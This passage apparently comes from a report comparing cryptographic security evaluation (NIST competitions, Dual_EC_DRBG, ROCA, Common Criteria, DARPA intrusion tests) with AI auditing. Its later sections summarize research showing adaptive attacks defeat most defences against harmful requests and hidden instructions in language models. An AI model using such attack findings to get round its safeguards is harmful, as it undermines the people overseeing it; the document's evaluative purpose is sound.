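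A stronger objection to averaging accountability scores is that excellent results on some elements do not make up for a missing one. A company with perfect logs would score well on average even if nobody had the right to demand to see them, but it would not be accountable.

Minimum scores deal with part of this problem. For purchases and safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends setting minimums for the total, each of the four parts and the share of indicators with evidence. A buyer could reject any company that misses any of these and use the total only to compare the rest. People would still have to agree on the minimums, but they would not have to decide how much transparency makes up for a missing complaints process.

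A profile can also produce a ranking when one company does at least as well as another on every measure. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic nearly did so against OpenAI, which earned only two points that Anthropic did not, one for its reward scheme for reporting faults and one for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic therefore ranks higher under any weights that do not strongly favour those two indicators. Neither Alder nor Birch matches the other on every measure, so a profile would leave the choice between them to the novelist and the hospital.

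## How cryptography tests a claim of security

Cryptographers agree in advance on what would count as a failure, so they have fewer disputes like those over how to weight a scorecard, which no experiment can settle. A claim that an encryption scheme is secure specifies a game between an attacker and the system, a limit on the attacker's resources, and a bound on the attacker's chance of winning. The judge-based definition of accountability, with its separate bounds on false and missing verdicts, follows the same pattern.

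### The encryption game

The basic game for encryption is called indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, or IND-CPA. In its simplest form, it has five steps:

1. The system generates a secret key.
2. The attacker chooses messages and receives their encryptions.
3. The attacker submits two new or old messages of equal length, *m*₀ and *m*₁.
4. The system secretly tosses a coin to choose *b* = 0 or *b* = 1, and returns the encryption of *m*_b.
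5. The attacker may request more encryptions, then makes a guess *b*′.

The attacker wins if *b*′ = *b*. Since a random guess wins half the time, what matters is the attacker's advantage:

Adv = |Pr[*b*′ = *b*] − 1/2|

A scheme is secure for the limits *t*, *q* and *ε* if no attacker who performs at most *t* operations and requests at most *q* encryptions has an advantage greater than *ε*.

Suppose a clinic encrypts each result as "positive" or "negative", and the same word always gives the same ciphertext. An attacker can request the encryption of "positive", compare it with the challenge ciphertext and win every time without learning the key. To pass this demanding test, a scheme therefore has to mix fresh randomness into every encryption. The two messages must have equal length because ciphertexts usually reveal roughly how long a message is, and the definition does not require a scheme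 to hide this.

A stronger game also lets the attacker decrypt any ciphertext except the challenge. NIST asked for this level of security in general-purpose encryption and accepted IND-CPA only where each key has a very short life (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022, *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*). For digital signatures, the attacker sees signatures on messages of its choice and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message.

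### What 128-bit security means

A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. In 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours by trying one key after another. A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values. A billion such machines, each a million times as fast, would take about 30,000 years to find one this way.

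A method's security rating in bits can differ from the length of its key. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for NIST, gives the same 128-bit rating to RSA with 3,072-bit keys and to an elliptic-curve method with 256-bit keys. Both need longer keys than a 128-bit cipher because attackers know faster ways to break them than trying every key. A large quantum computer could break both, so the rating applies only to attacks by ordinary computers.

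An attack on a system with 128-bit security can still succeed. An attacker who tries 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys has about one chance in 268 million of finding the right one. The rating also depends on which attacks people know about, and it does not account for errors such as a programmer leaving the key in a public file.

For post-quantum cryptography, which should also resist attacks by quantum computers, NIST replaced the single number with five categories. To meet the lowest, the best attack on a scheme must take more resources than searching for the key of AES-128, an established cipher, under any plausible weighting of processing, memory and time. Everyone makes the same comparison, but researchers still disagree about which weightings are plausible. Alagic and colleagues report that new attacks put all three versions of Kyber, an encryption scheme, slightly below their targets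 if memory access is not counted. Kyber's designers expect all three versions to meet the targets when memory is counted realistically.

### Competitions as benchmarks

NIST has used public competitions to choose its main cryptographic standards since the 1990s. It publishes the criteria, researchers submit complete designs, and anyone may attack them. The table omits entries that NIST rejected at the start as incomplete or unsuitable.

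| Competition | Opened | Entries accepted | Left after each later selection | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (encryption with a shared key) | 1997 | 15 | 5 | Rijndael, 2000 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2007 | 51 | 14, then 5 | Keccak, 2012 |
| Post-quantum encryption and signatures | 2016 | 69 | 26, then 15 | 4 in 2022, 1 in 2025 |
| Additional post-quantum signatures | 2022 | 40 | 14, then 9 | Undecided |

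NIST's post-quantum process began with 82 submissions from groups in 25 countries, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). NIST ranked security first among its criteria and cost second, followed by qualities such as simplicity and flexibility. It encouraged proofs of security but did not require them. It allowed only small changes between rounds, so that attacks on one version would still be informative about the next.

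The performance comparisons show how a benchmark can take account of different users. On an ordinary PC processor, the signature scheme Falcon performed better overall than Dilithium because its keys and signatures are smaller. On a small ARM chip without hardware for floating-point arithmetic, Falcon signed so slowly that Dilithium performed better overall. NIST chose both schemes and recommended Dilithium as the main one, partly because Falcon's complexity could cause programming errors. Averaging the results from the two processors would have hidden Falcon's advantage on the PC, which was the reason to keep it.

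The comparison also depended on what was counted. Two versions of NTRU, another encryption scheme, took about 11 times as long as Kyber to generate a key. But when Alagic and colleagues added the estimated time to send the data, the total for one of these versions was less than 30 per cent higher than Kyber's. They repeated the comparison with several estimates of the sending time.

### Rainbow and SIKE

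A weak design can survive years of public attack and reach the late rounds. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, was one of seven finalists that NIST named in July 2020. In February 2022, the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack that recovered a secret key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop.

SIKE, an encryption scheme based on ideas from 2011, lasted a few months longer. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022, and later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) record in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that SIKE's designers acknowledged it was insecure and advised people to stop using it.

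The competition worked in both cases, since NIST had standardised neither scheme. Even so, within about two years researchers had broken two of the 15 designs that had survived two rounds of review. That is 13 per cent, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 40 per cent even if the designs are treated as independent. Seven of the 15 relied on mathematical problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, so the designs were not independent and a single discovery might have weakened several at once.

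A cryptographic scheme's survival against attacks is a different kind of evidence from a random sample. An auditor who checks 300 randomly chosen emails can calculate a limit on the share of bad ones. Failed attacks give no such limit, because researchers try the methods they know, and the next attack may use mathematics that nobody has applied to the problem. Survival is stronger evidence when many people have tried many approaches over a long time. The best-known general attack on AES-128, published in 2011, reduces the work of finding a key by only about a factor of four.

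NIST responds to this uncertainty by standardising schemes that rely on different hard problems, which reduces the risk that one discovery breaks them all.

### The post-quantum standards in 2026

NIST finalized three standards in August 2024. ML-KEM, formerly Kyber, lets two parties agree on a secret key. ML-DSA, formerly Dilithium, and SLH-DSA, formerly SPHINCS+, produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on lattices, while SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

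The rest of the programme has been slower. NIST planned to publish a draft standard for HQC in early 2026 and a final version in 2027, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Announces HQC as Fifth Standardized Post Quantum Algorithm*. But the publication list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a page updated in August 2026, contained no draft for HQC or Falcon, although Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* had described the Falcon draft as imminent.

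In May 2026, nine other signature schemes entered a third round that NIST expects to last about two years (NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026)). In an earlier report, NIST doubted the security of one of them, SNOVA, because of its novelty and history of attacks (quoted in *On the Security of Round 2 SNOVA* by Wang, Chou and colleagues (2025), who helped design the scheme). NIST kept SNOVA in the competition, where researchers can continue to attack it, but did not recommend that anyone use it.

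Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will also discourage use of the older public-key methods after 2030 and disallow it under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. A security rating can thus expire before anyone has built a quantum computer that can break the method, partly because an attacker can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

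### Dual_EC_DRBG

An open design and a precise test did not prevent a failure in NIST's own standards. Software creates keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards. If the generator's secret state is *s*, it outputs most of a coordinate of *sQ* and derives its next state from *sP*. Suppose that whoever picked the points chose *P* = *dQ* and kept *d*. Then

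*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*)

Someone who knew *d* could recover *sQ* from a little output, multiply it by *d* and predict everything the generator produced afterwards. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate of *sQ*, leaving about 65,000 possibilities to try. Nobody else could find *d* or show that anyone knew it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out in 2007. The generator was still in the standard in 2013, when newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the NSA had deliberately weakened it. NIST then advised against using the generator and removed it from the standard in 2015.

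Anyone could read the algorithm, but outsiders could not find out how the NSA had chosen the points. Daniel Brown, a cryptographer who published a security proof for the generator in 2006, had noted that the proof needed *Q* to be random. The mathematics was sound, but no outsider could check that assumption. The public parameters of some zero-knowledge proofs carry the same risk if one party generates them alone.

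An expert panel that reviewed NIST's methods in 2014 concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to assess and reject it. NIST hired more cryptographers, and in 2016 it published principles for developing standards, including transparency, openness and public review. Designers have also learned to rely less on trust. Kyber, for example, derives its public matrix from a random string, so no authority has to choose fixed values for everyone.

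### What security proofs leave out

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) that security proofs often give users less assurance than they seem to. A proof typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. The proof may contain a mistake, like the one that went unnoticed for seven years in the original proof for a widely used form of RSA encryption. It also covers only the attacks in its model, which may leave out attacks that work out a computer's key from its timing or power use.

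Their other main objection concerns loose bounds. Suppose a proof turns an attack with advantage *ε* into a solution to the hard problem with probability *ε*/*q*, where *q* is the number of requests the attacker makes. If no feasible method solves the problem with a probability above 2⁻¹²⁸, the proof guarantees only that

*ε* ≤ *q* × 2⁻¹²⁸

With 2⁴⁰ requests, the limit is 2⁻⁸⁸, about a trillion times weaker than a user might expect. Designers can make up the difference with longer keys, but this makes the scheme slower, and many accept the gap.

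Oded Goldreich's reply, *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defended rigorous definitions and proofs as essential to the field and accused Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding it. A loose proof does not mean that a better attack exists. Attackers and users can also see from a proof exactly which assumptions to examine. Brown's remark about *Q* is an example, although NIST did not act on the warning in time.

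Both sides are partly right, and NIST's decisions reflect this. Kyber has a tight security proof against ordinary attackers in a model that treats its hash function as perfectly random. The proof is loose for attackers who can query that function with a quantum computer, unless one makes further assumptions. NIST standardised Kyber anyway, after considering the best known attacks as well as the proofs. Rainbow shows the risk of relying on a problem's reputation for being hard. Alagic and colleagues explain that its security argument involved two problems that are hard in the worst case, but that this does not mean the instances a cryptographic scheme uses are hard.

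### Whether the method transfers to AI

The cryptographic method depends on a precise definition of what counts as a break, a public design, a system that stays the same, and attackers with a reason to publish. AI measures vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| AI measure | Precise break | Public design | Stable object | Attackers can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Yes, an accepted false claim | Yes, for published protocols | Yes, the committed weights | Yes |
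| Neural network verification | Yes, a counterexample | Yes | Yes, a fixed network | Yes, including rival teams |
| Seeded-fault tests such as AuditBench | Mostly, a missed fault | Yes, including the answers | Yes, released models | Yes |
| Metrics for an agent's record | Partly, since each company sets thresholds | Yes, for the formulas | Rarely, as the software changes | Only with access to the records |
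| Audit of a commercial frontier model | Rarely | No | Only for a fixed version | Often subject to redaction |
| Assurance level | No | Yes, for the criteria | Only until a significant change | Depends on the audit |

For the email agent, a break can be defined precisely. In a security game, an attacker could send the agent up to *q* messages and win if an account number from the customer database left the company. Anyone with the database could check who won. But a test with 3,000 messages covers only the attackers who wrote them, whereas a cryptographic bound covers every attacker within the stated limits. Cryptographers obtain that bound by assuming that a well-studied problem is hard, and nobody has a comparable problem on which to base a proof that a language model will behave well. For a harm such as bad medical advice, people disagree even about the rules of the game.

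The reason for making a design public goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. A key is easy to replace after a leak, but a company cannot quickly replace a commercial model's weights. The weights are also the most valuable part of the model's design, so the company has a strong reason to keep them secret. It can still publish its safeguards, its test procedures and the rules for its logs. Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that outsiders should not rely for long on a safeguard that works only while attackers do not know about it.

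The principle can also apply to benchmarks, with the individual test questions serving as the key. Researchers could publish how they write questions, plant faults and calculate scores. They would keep the current questions secret, because questions lose their value when models can memorise them, and replace them after use.

Stability is harder to achieve. NIST spent almost eight years on its post-quantum process before publishing the first standards, and it restricted changes along the way. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before the model was released. A commitment can prove that the weights have not changed since a test, but it cannot make a company keep them in use through years of failed attacks. Small components that change slowly, such as a mail gateway or a log format, are better suited to this kind of scrutiny than the model itself.

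The last condition is that people who find faults have a motive to publish them. An academic who breaks a finalist in a NIST competition gains a reputation by publishing, and needs no permission because the design is public. People who find a way round an AI safeguard may prefer to use or sell the method, and an evaluator with access to a company's systems may have signed an agreement that limits what it can disclose. Intelligence agencies also have reasons to keep their attacks on ciphers secret, so a lack of published attacks is imperfect evidence of security even in cryptography. It is weaker evidence for AI unless outsiders have enough access to look for faults, are rewarded for finding them and are free to publish them.

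## What security certificates and test sets have shown

Even if the algorithms in a bank card have survived years of public attack, the card's buyer needs to know whether the rest of it is secure. Governments have certified whole products since the 1980s, and researchers have shared test sets for security tools since the 1990s. These certificates and test sets resemble the certificates and benchmarks people now propose for AI.

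### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating computer systems, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. They had seven classes, from D, for systems that met none of the higher requirements, to A1:

- C1 systems let users protect their files from one another.
- C2 added individual logins and a record of each user's actions.
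- B1 added labels such as "secret" that ordinary users could not override.
- B2 and B3 required a clearer design around a small, well-tested security core.
- A1 had the same functions as B3, but the maker also had to verify the design with formal methods.

Each class, such as C2, combined a set of functions with a level of scrutiny, so buyers could directly compare two systems in the same class. The functions suited military computers that kept secrets, but not every product. In *SoK*, a survey of how product evaluations fail, Patel (2026) reports that users also complained that evaluations were too slow and that people did not run the certified configurations.

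The Common Criteria, an international standard in use since about 2000, treats a product's security functions separately from how thoroughly they are examined. The maker writes a Security Target, which lists the functions and defines which parts of the product will be examined. A private laboratory then checks the maker's evidence against the target and runs its own tests, and a national authority reviews the work (*Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, 2019). Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) mostly grade how thorough this examination was. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as described. At EAL4, it also reviews the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply a formally verified design.

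A product can therefore earn a high level against an undemanding target. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) cites a certified network camera whose report assumed that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera against one. The Illinois law under which AI developers will be audited against their own safety frameworks has a similar weakness. In both cases, an outsider should set the scope, or at least publish it next to the grade.

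The United States has replaced the EALs with a system in which every product in a category, such as network devices, must meet the same published requirements, no more and no less. This makes products easier to compare, but buyers no longer see a grade for how deeply each product was evaluated.

The depth of testing can also vary within a single evaluation. Patel, who evaluated products at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, explains that a device is easy to test when it answers connections and much harder when it has to start them, but the certificate records a pass for both. The search for vulnerabilities is often limited to publicly known problems and to attackers with basic skills. One certified terminal for entering card PINs was compromised with a paperclip pushed through a small hole in the case. Patel's account comes from one evaluator and gives no failure rates, but it supports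 grading each requirement separately, including in AI audits.

### The ROCA flaw

In 2017 researchers found a serious flaw, known as ROCA, in certified chips made by Infineon. An RSA key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can forge the owner's signature. Infineon's software chose primes with a special structure, which left far fewer possible primes than there should have been.

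*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the vulnerability affected at least tens of millions of devices. Breaking a vulnerable 2,048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core, and half that on average. A thousand cores working in parallel would need at most about five weeks. Checking whether a key was vulnerable took only microseconds on an ordinary laptop.

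The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5 or higher and under FIPS 140, a separate standard for cryptography, according to CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' own page. The evaluation covered the faulty software, since some of the chips' certificates listed it by version. Patel notes that the evaluators had claimed the chips could resist highly capable attackers. The evaluation had been thorough, but nobody had thought of this attack. This is a reason to test assurance levels for AI with seeded faults.

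Governments also struggled to learn which products were affected. A memo to EU members in June 2017 named two vulnerable card products. Estonia's identity card used a different certified chip with the same software. Its government did not learn of the problem until early September, shortly before elections with online voting. It blocked the affected cards on 3 November and began replacing their certificates, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). Janovsky and colleagues later built a tool that links 16 product certificates to the flaw and finds another 119 that refer to those 16.

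Certificates need a list of components that a computer can search. Many AI agents rely on the same few models, so each agent's audit record should identify the exact model it uses, for example by the model's cryptographic commitment. If an auditor found a fault in one agent's model, customers could then find the other agents that use it.

### FIPS 140 and the cost of a patch

FIPS 140 covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, sign messages and generate keys. An accredited laboratory tests each module against one of four security levels, and a joint US and Canadian programme validates it. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules.

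A validation applies to one exact version of a module, so if the maker repairs a flaw, the repaired module has no validation until the programme accepts the change. In the meantime, an agency must choose between a validated module with a known flaw and a safer one without validation. Patel describes the same dilemma under the Common Criteria, because attackers can exploit a flaw faster than the certification authority can review the repair.

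Certification authorities allow shortened reviews for minor changes. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products in which someone had found a vulnerability after certification. One update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product received its certificate. In several others, vulnerabilities were dismissed as outside the scope of the evaluation, but the reasoning was in confidential reports.

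If an AI certificate lapsed after every change, companies would have the same incentive to delay repairs. Certifiers could state in advance which changes leave a certificate valid, and give urgent safety repairs a short grace period. That period would need a firm limit, since a company could describe any change as a repair.

Patel also recommends that certified products have a command that shows whether they are still in the certified configuration. In the email case, such a command could show which model the agent is running and whether its filter is on. Customers would have seen that the manager had switched the filter off, provided the company could not falsify the report.

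### What the certificate database shows

Janovsky and colleagues collected all 5,356 certificates on the Common Criteria portal and automatically compared them with a US government database of vulnerabilities. They found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, or about 7 per cent. But their method could match only 684 certificates to the database's list of products, and about half of those had known vulnerabilities. The 7 per cent figure excludes vulnerable products that the method could not match, but half is probably too high for certified products in general, because many products enter the list only after someone finds a flaw in them.

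About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified. The other 41 per cent were already public, but the laboratories did not necessarily miss them, because the maker may have fixed them in the certified version without saying so.

The study also includes a rare test of whether products with higher assurance levels are more secure. The rank correlation between a product's EAL and its number of known vulnerabilities was almost zero, at −0.02. The correlation with their average severity was −0.28, so products with higher levels tended to have somewhat less severe flaws. Janovsky and colleagues call this a strong relationship, but it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in ranks.

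Even this may not be an effect of the evaluation, since careful makers might both write safer software and seek higher levels. The analysis also left out smartcards, which often have high levels, because their makers rarely report flaws to the public database.

Collecting comparable data on the AI Assurance Levels would require a public register that gave every audit an identifier and linked the audit to any faults found later. If highly graded systems had as many serious faults as the rest, buyers would know not to pay extra for the grade.

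### The DARPA intrusion-detection tests

An intrusion-detection system is a program that watches computers or a network for signs of an attack. In 1998 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a large public test for such systems, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that using recordings from a real network would have exposed private messages, and that live attacks could have damaged the network.

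The laboratory simulated a small Air Force base. Programs imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending email, visiting copies of websites and writing software. The laboratory then launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types. Six research groups received seven weeks of data with the attacks labelled, to adjust their systems, and two weeks of unlabelled data for the test.

At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63 to 93 per cent of the attacks whose types had appeared in the labelled data, depending on the category. They missed roughly half of the new attacks in two categories, including some that gave an outsider complete control of a machine. Detection rates for AI audits should likewise be reported separately for familiar and new faults.

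The 1999 test added computers running Windows NT. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that eight groups faced more than 200 attacks of 58 types. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*, two of the three weeks of training data contained no attacks, so that systems could learn what normal traffic looked like.

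That made the realism of the normal traffic crucial. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the laboratory had published almost no evidence that this traffic was realistic. The laboratory said it resembled the traffic of real bases, but the only statistics it offered were about words and word pairs in emails. A false-alarm rate measured on artificial traffic might therefore be a poor guide to the rate on a real network.

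McHugh also criticised how the laboratory ran the test and presented the results:

- The developers tested their own systems, and may have prepared the data in different ways.
- Some systems examined only part of the traffic, but the results gave false alarms per day as if all of them had examined everything.
- The laboratory compared the systems with a simple program that it called typical of commercial products, without testing any commercial product.

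The unit of a false-alarm rate matters because ten false alarms a day could mean one in a thousand connections for a system that examines 10,000 a day, but one in a hundred for a system that examines 1,000. An AI audit should specify whether its false-alarm rate counts flagged messages, conversations or whole models.

McHugh still considered the test the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison, and researchers kept using the data. Later work found that the normal traffic from 1999 contained traces of the simulation, which could make some detectors look better than they were. The organisers of the KDD Cup, a 1999 data-mining contest, had turned the 1998 data into a simpler set. KDnuggets (2007) published criticism of that set. A cleaned-up version appeared in 2009, and researchers were still testing detectors on it in the 2020s.

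A test set's popularity is poor evidence of its quality, because researchers may keep using an old one to compare their results with earlier papers. Publishers of a benchmark for AI auditors could set a date for reviewing or retiring it, and should show how the planted faults differ from those found in real systems.

### Flaws in security benchmarks

Researchers can also misuse a good test set. *Benchmarking Crimes* (Van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) checked 50 papers from the four leading computer security conferences for 22 kinds of flaw. The papers, 16 from 2010 and 34 from 2015, proposed defences for software, and most of the flaws concerned measuring how much a defence slows a computer down. Two people read every paper independently and disagreed about some detail in only eight.

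The papers had an average of five flaws each, and only one had none. Of all the cases in which a flaw was possible, 30 per cent either had it or gave too little information to rule it out, and this share was the same in both years. The most common flaws were:

- giving no indication of random variation in the measurements (80 per cent of the papers to which this applied);
- using only part of a benchmark without a good reason (69 per cent).

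Of the 19 papers whose defences could raise false alarms or miss attacks, six did not measure how often this happened. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate cheating.

Some flaws are simple errors of arithmetic. Suppose defence A takes twice as long as defence B on one program and half as long on another. The average of the two ratios is

(2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25

which makes A look 25 per cent slower than B. But dividing B's times by A's gives the same average, so B also looks 25 per cent slower than A. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, since √(2 × 0.5) = 1 whichever defence comes first. Half of the 2015 papers that averaged such ratios used the wrong kind of average.

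Researchers working on proofs of inference and record-keeping for AI agents also compete on low overhead. Software that adds only a few milliseconds on a mostly idle test machine could slow a busy server considerably. Readers need the full set of tests, the variation between runs and the load on the machine. Van der Kouwe and colleagues' survey suggests that peer review alone does not ensure that papers report these details. A checklist might not either, since most of these flaws had been listed online since 2010.

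### Attackers who know the defence

Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model fail, has led to a stricter rule for testing security. Testers must know how the defence works and design their attacks against it. Attacks older than the defence can't show whether it would stop a real opponent, who can study it and adapt.

In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied this rule to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partially. The designers had tested their defences, but had not tried hard enough to break them.

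In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defences meant to stop language models from following harmful requests or instructions hidden in the material they read. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

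An attack success rate for an AI system means little unless the report states what the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and whether they could adapt after a failure. The program Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but those attacks were fixed in advance, so the test does not show how Aegis would perform against an attacker who had read its rules.

A sound proof of robustness holds even against an informed attacker, but only for inputs in the stated range.

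### Whether observation can refute a security claim

One successful attack can disprove a claim that a system is secure, but no observation can prove it, because the next attack might succeed. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research therefore concludes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that nobody can refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security.

Take the claim "A system is secure only if its users change their passwords every month." A counterexample would have to be

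a secure system whose users do not change their passwords every month

Such systems may exist, but no one can identify one by observation, because that would require showing that it is secure. If attackers have never broken into a system, a defender of the rule can attribute that to luck.

Claims that a security measure is sufficient can be disproved. If someone breaks into a system whose users change their passwords every month, then monthly password changes are not enough to make a system secure. Experience can therefore show that a list of precautions is too short, but it cannot show that the list is too long. Auditing standards for AI could grow in the same way, with each incident adding a requirement and no evidence being strong enough to remove one.

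The usual reply is to replace "secure" with a specific claim under a stated threat model. For example, a company might claim that an attacker who can send the email agent any message, but cannot alter the mail gateway, will never receive an account number from the customer database. A single disclosure would refute this claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) draws on the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos to defend a similar view, that security claims, like scientific theories and even mathematical theorems, should improve through counterexamples.

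When the goal is stated, some claims that a measure is necessary can also be tested. For example, the claim that auditors need the agent's own log to detect a disclosure would be false if an auditor found one using only the gateway's copies of the emails. Herley's argument still applies when the goal is security in general. Even with a stated goal, a lack of counterexamples does not prove that a measure is necessary.

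A threat model can also omit an important attack. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system core, lets information flow only where its security policy allows. Five years later, others discovered Spectre, a processor flaw that violated this property, as *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) recounts. The proof had relied on assumptions about the hardware that turned out to be false.

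A company could exploit this by adding assumptions until its claim was almost impossible to refute, much as the camera's evaluators assumed a safe local network. Before relying on such a claim, a customer has to compare the assumptions with how it will use the agent. For example, if the agent can also post messages to a chat service, a claim about the mail gateway does not cover those messages.
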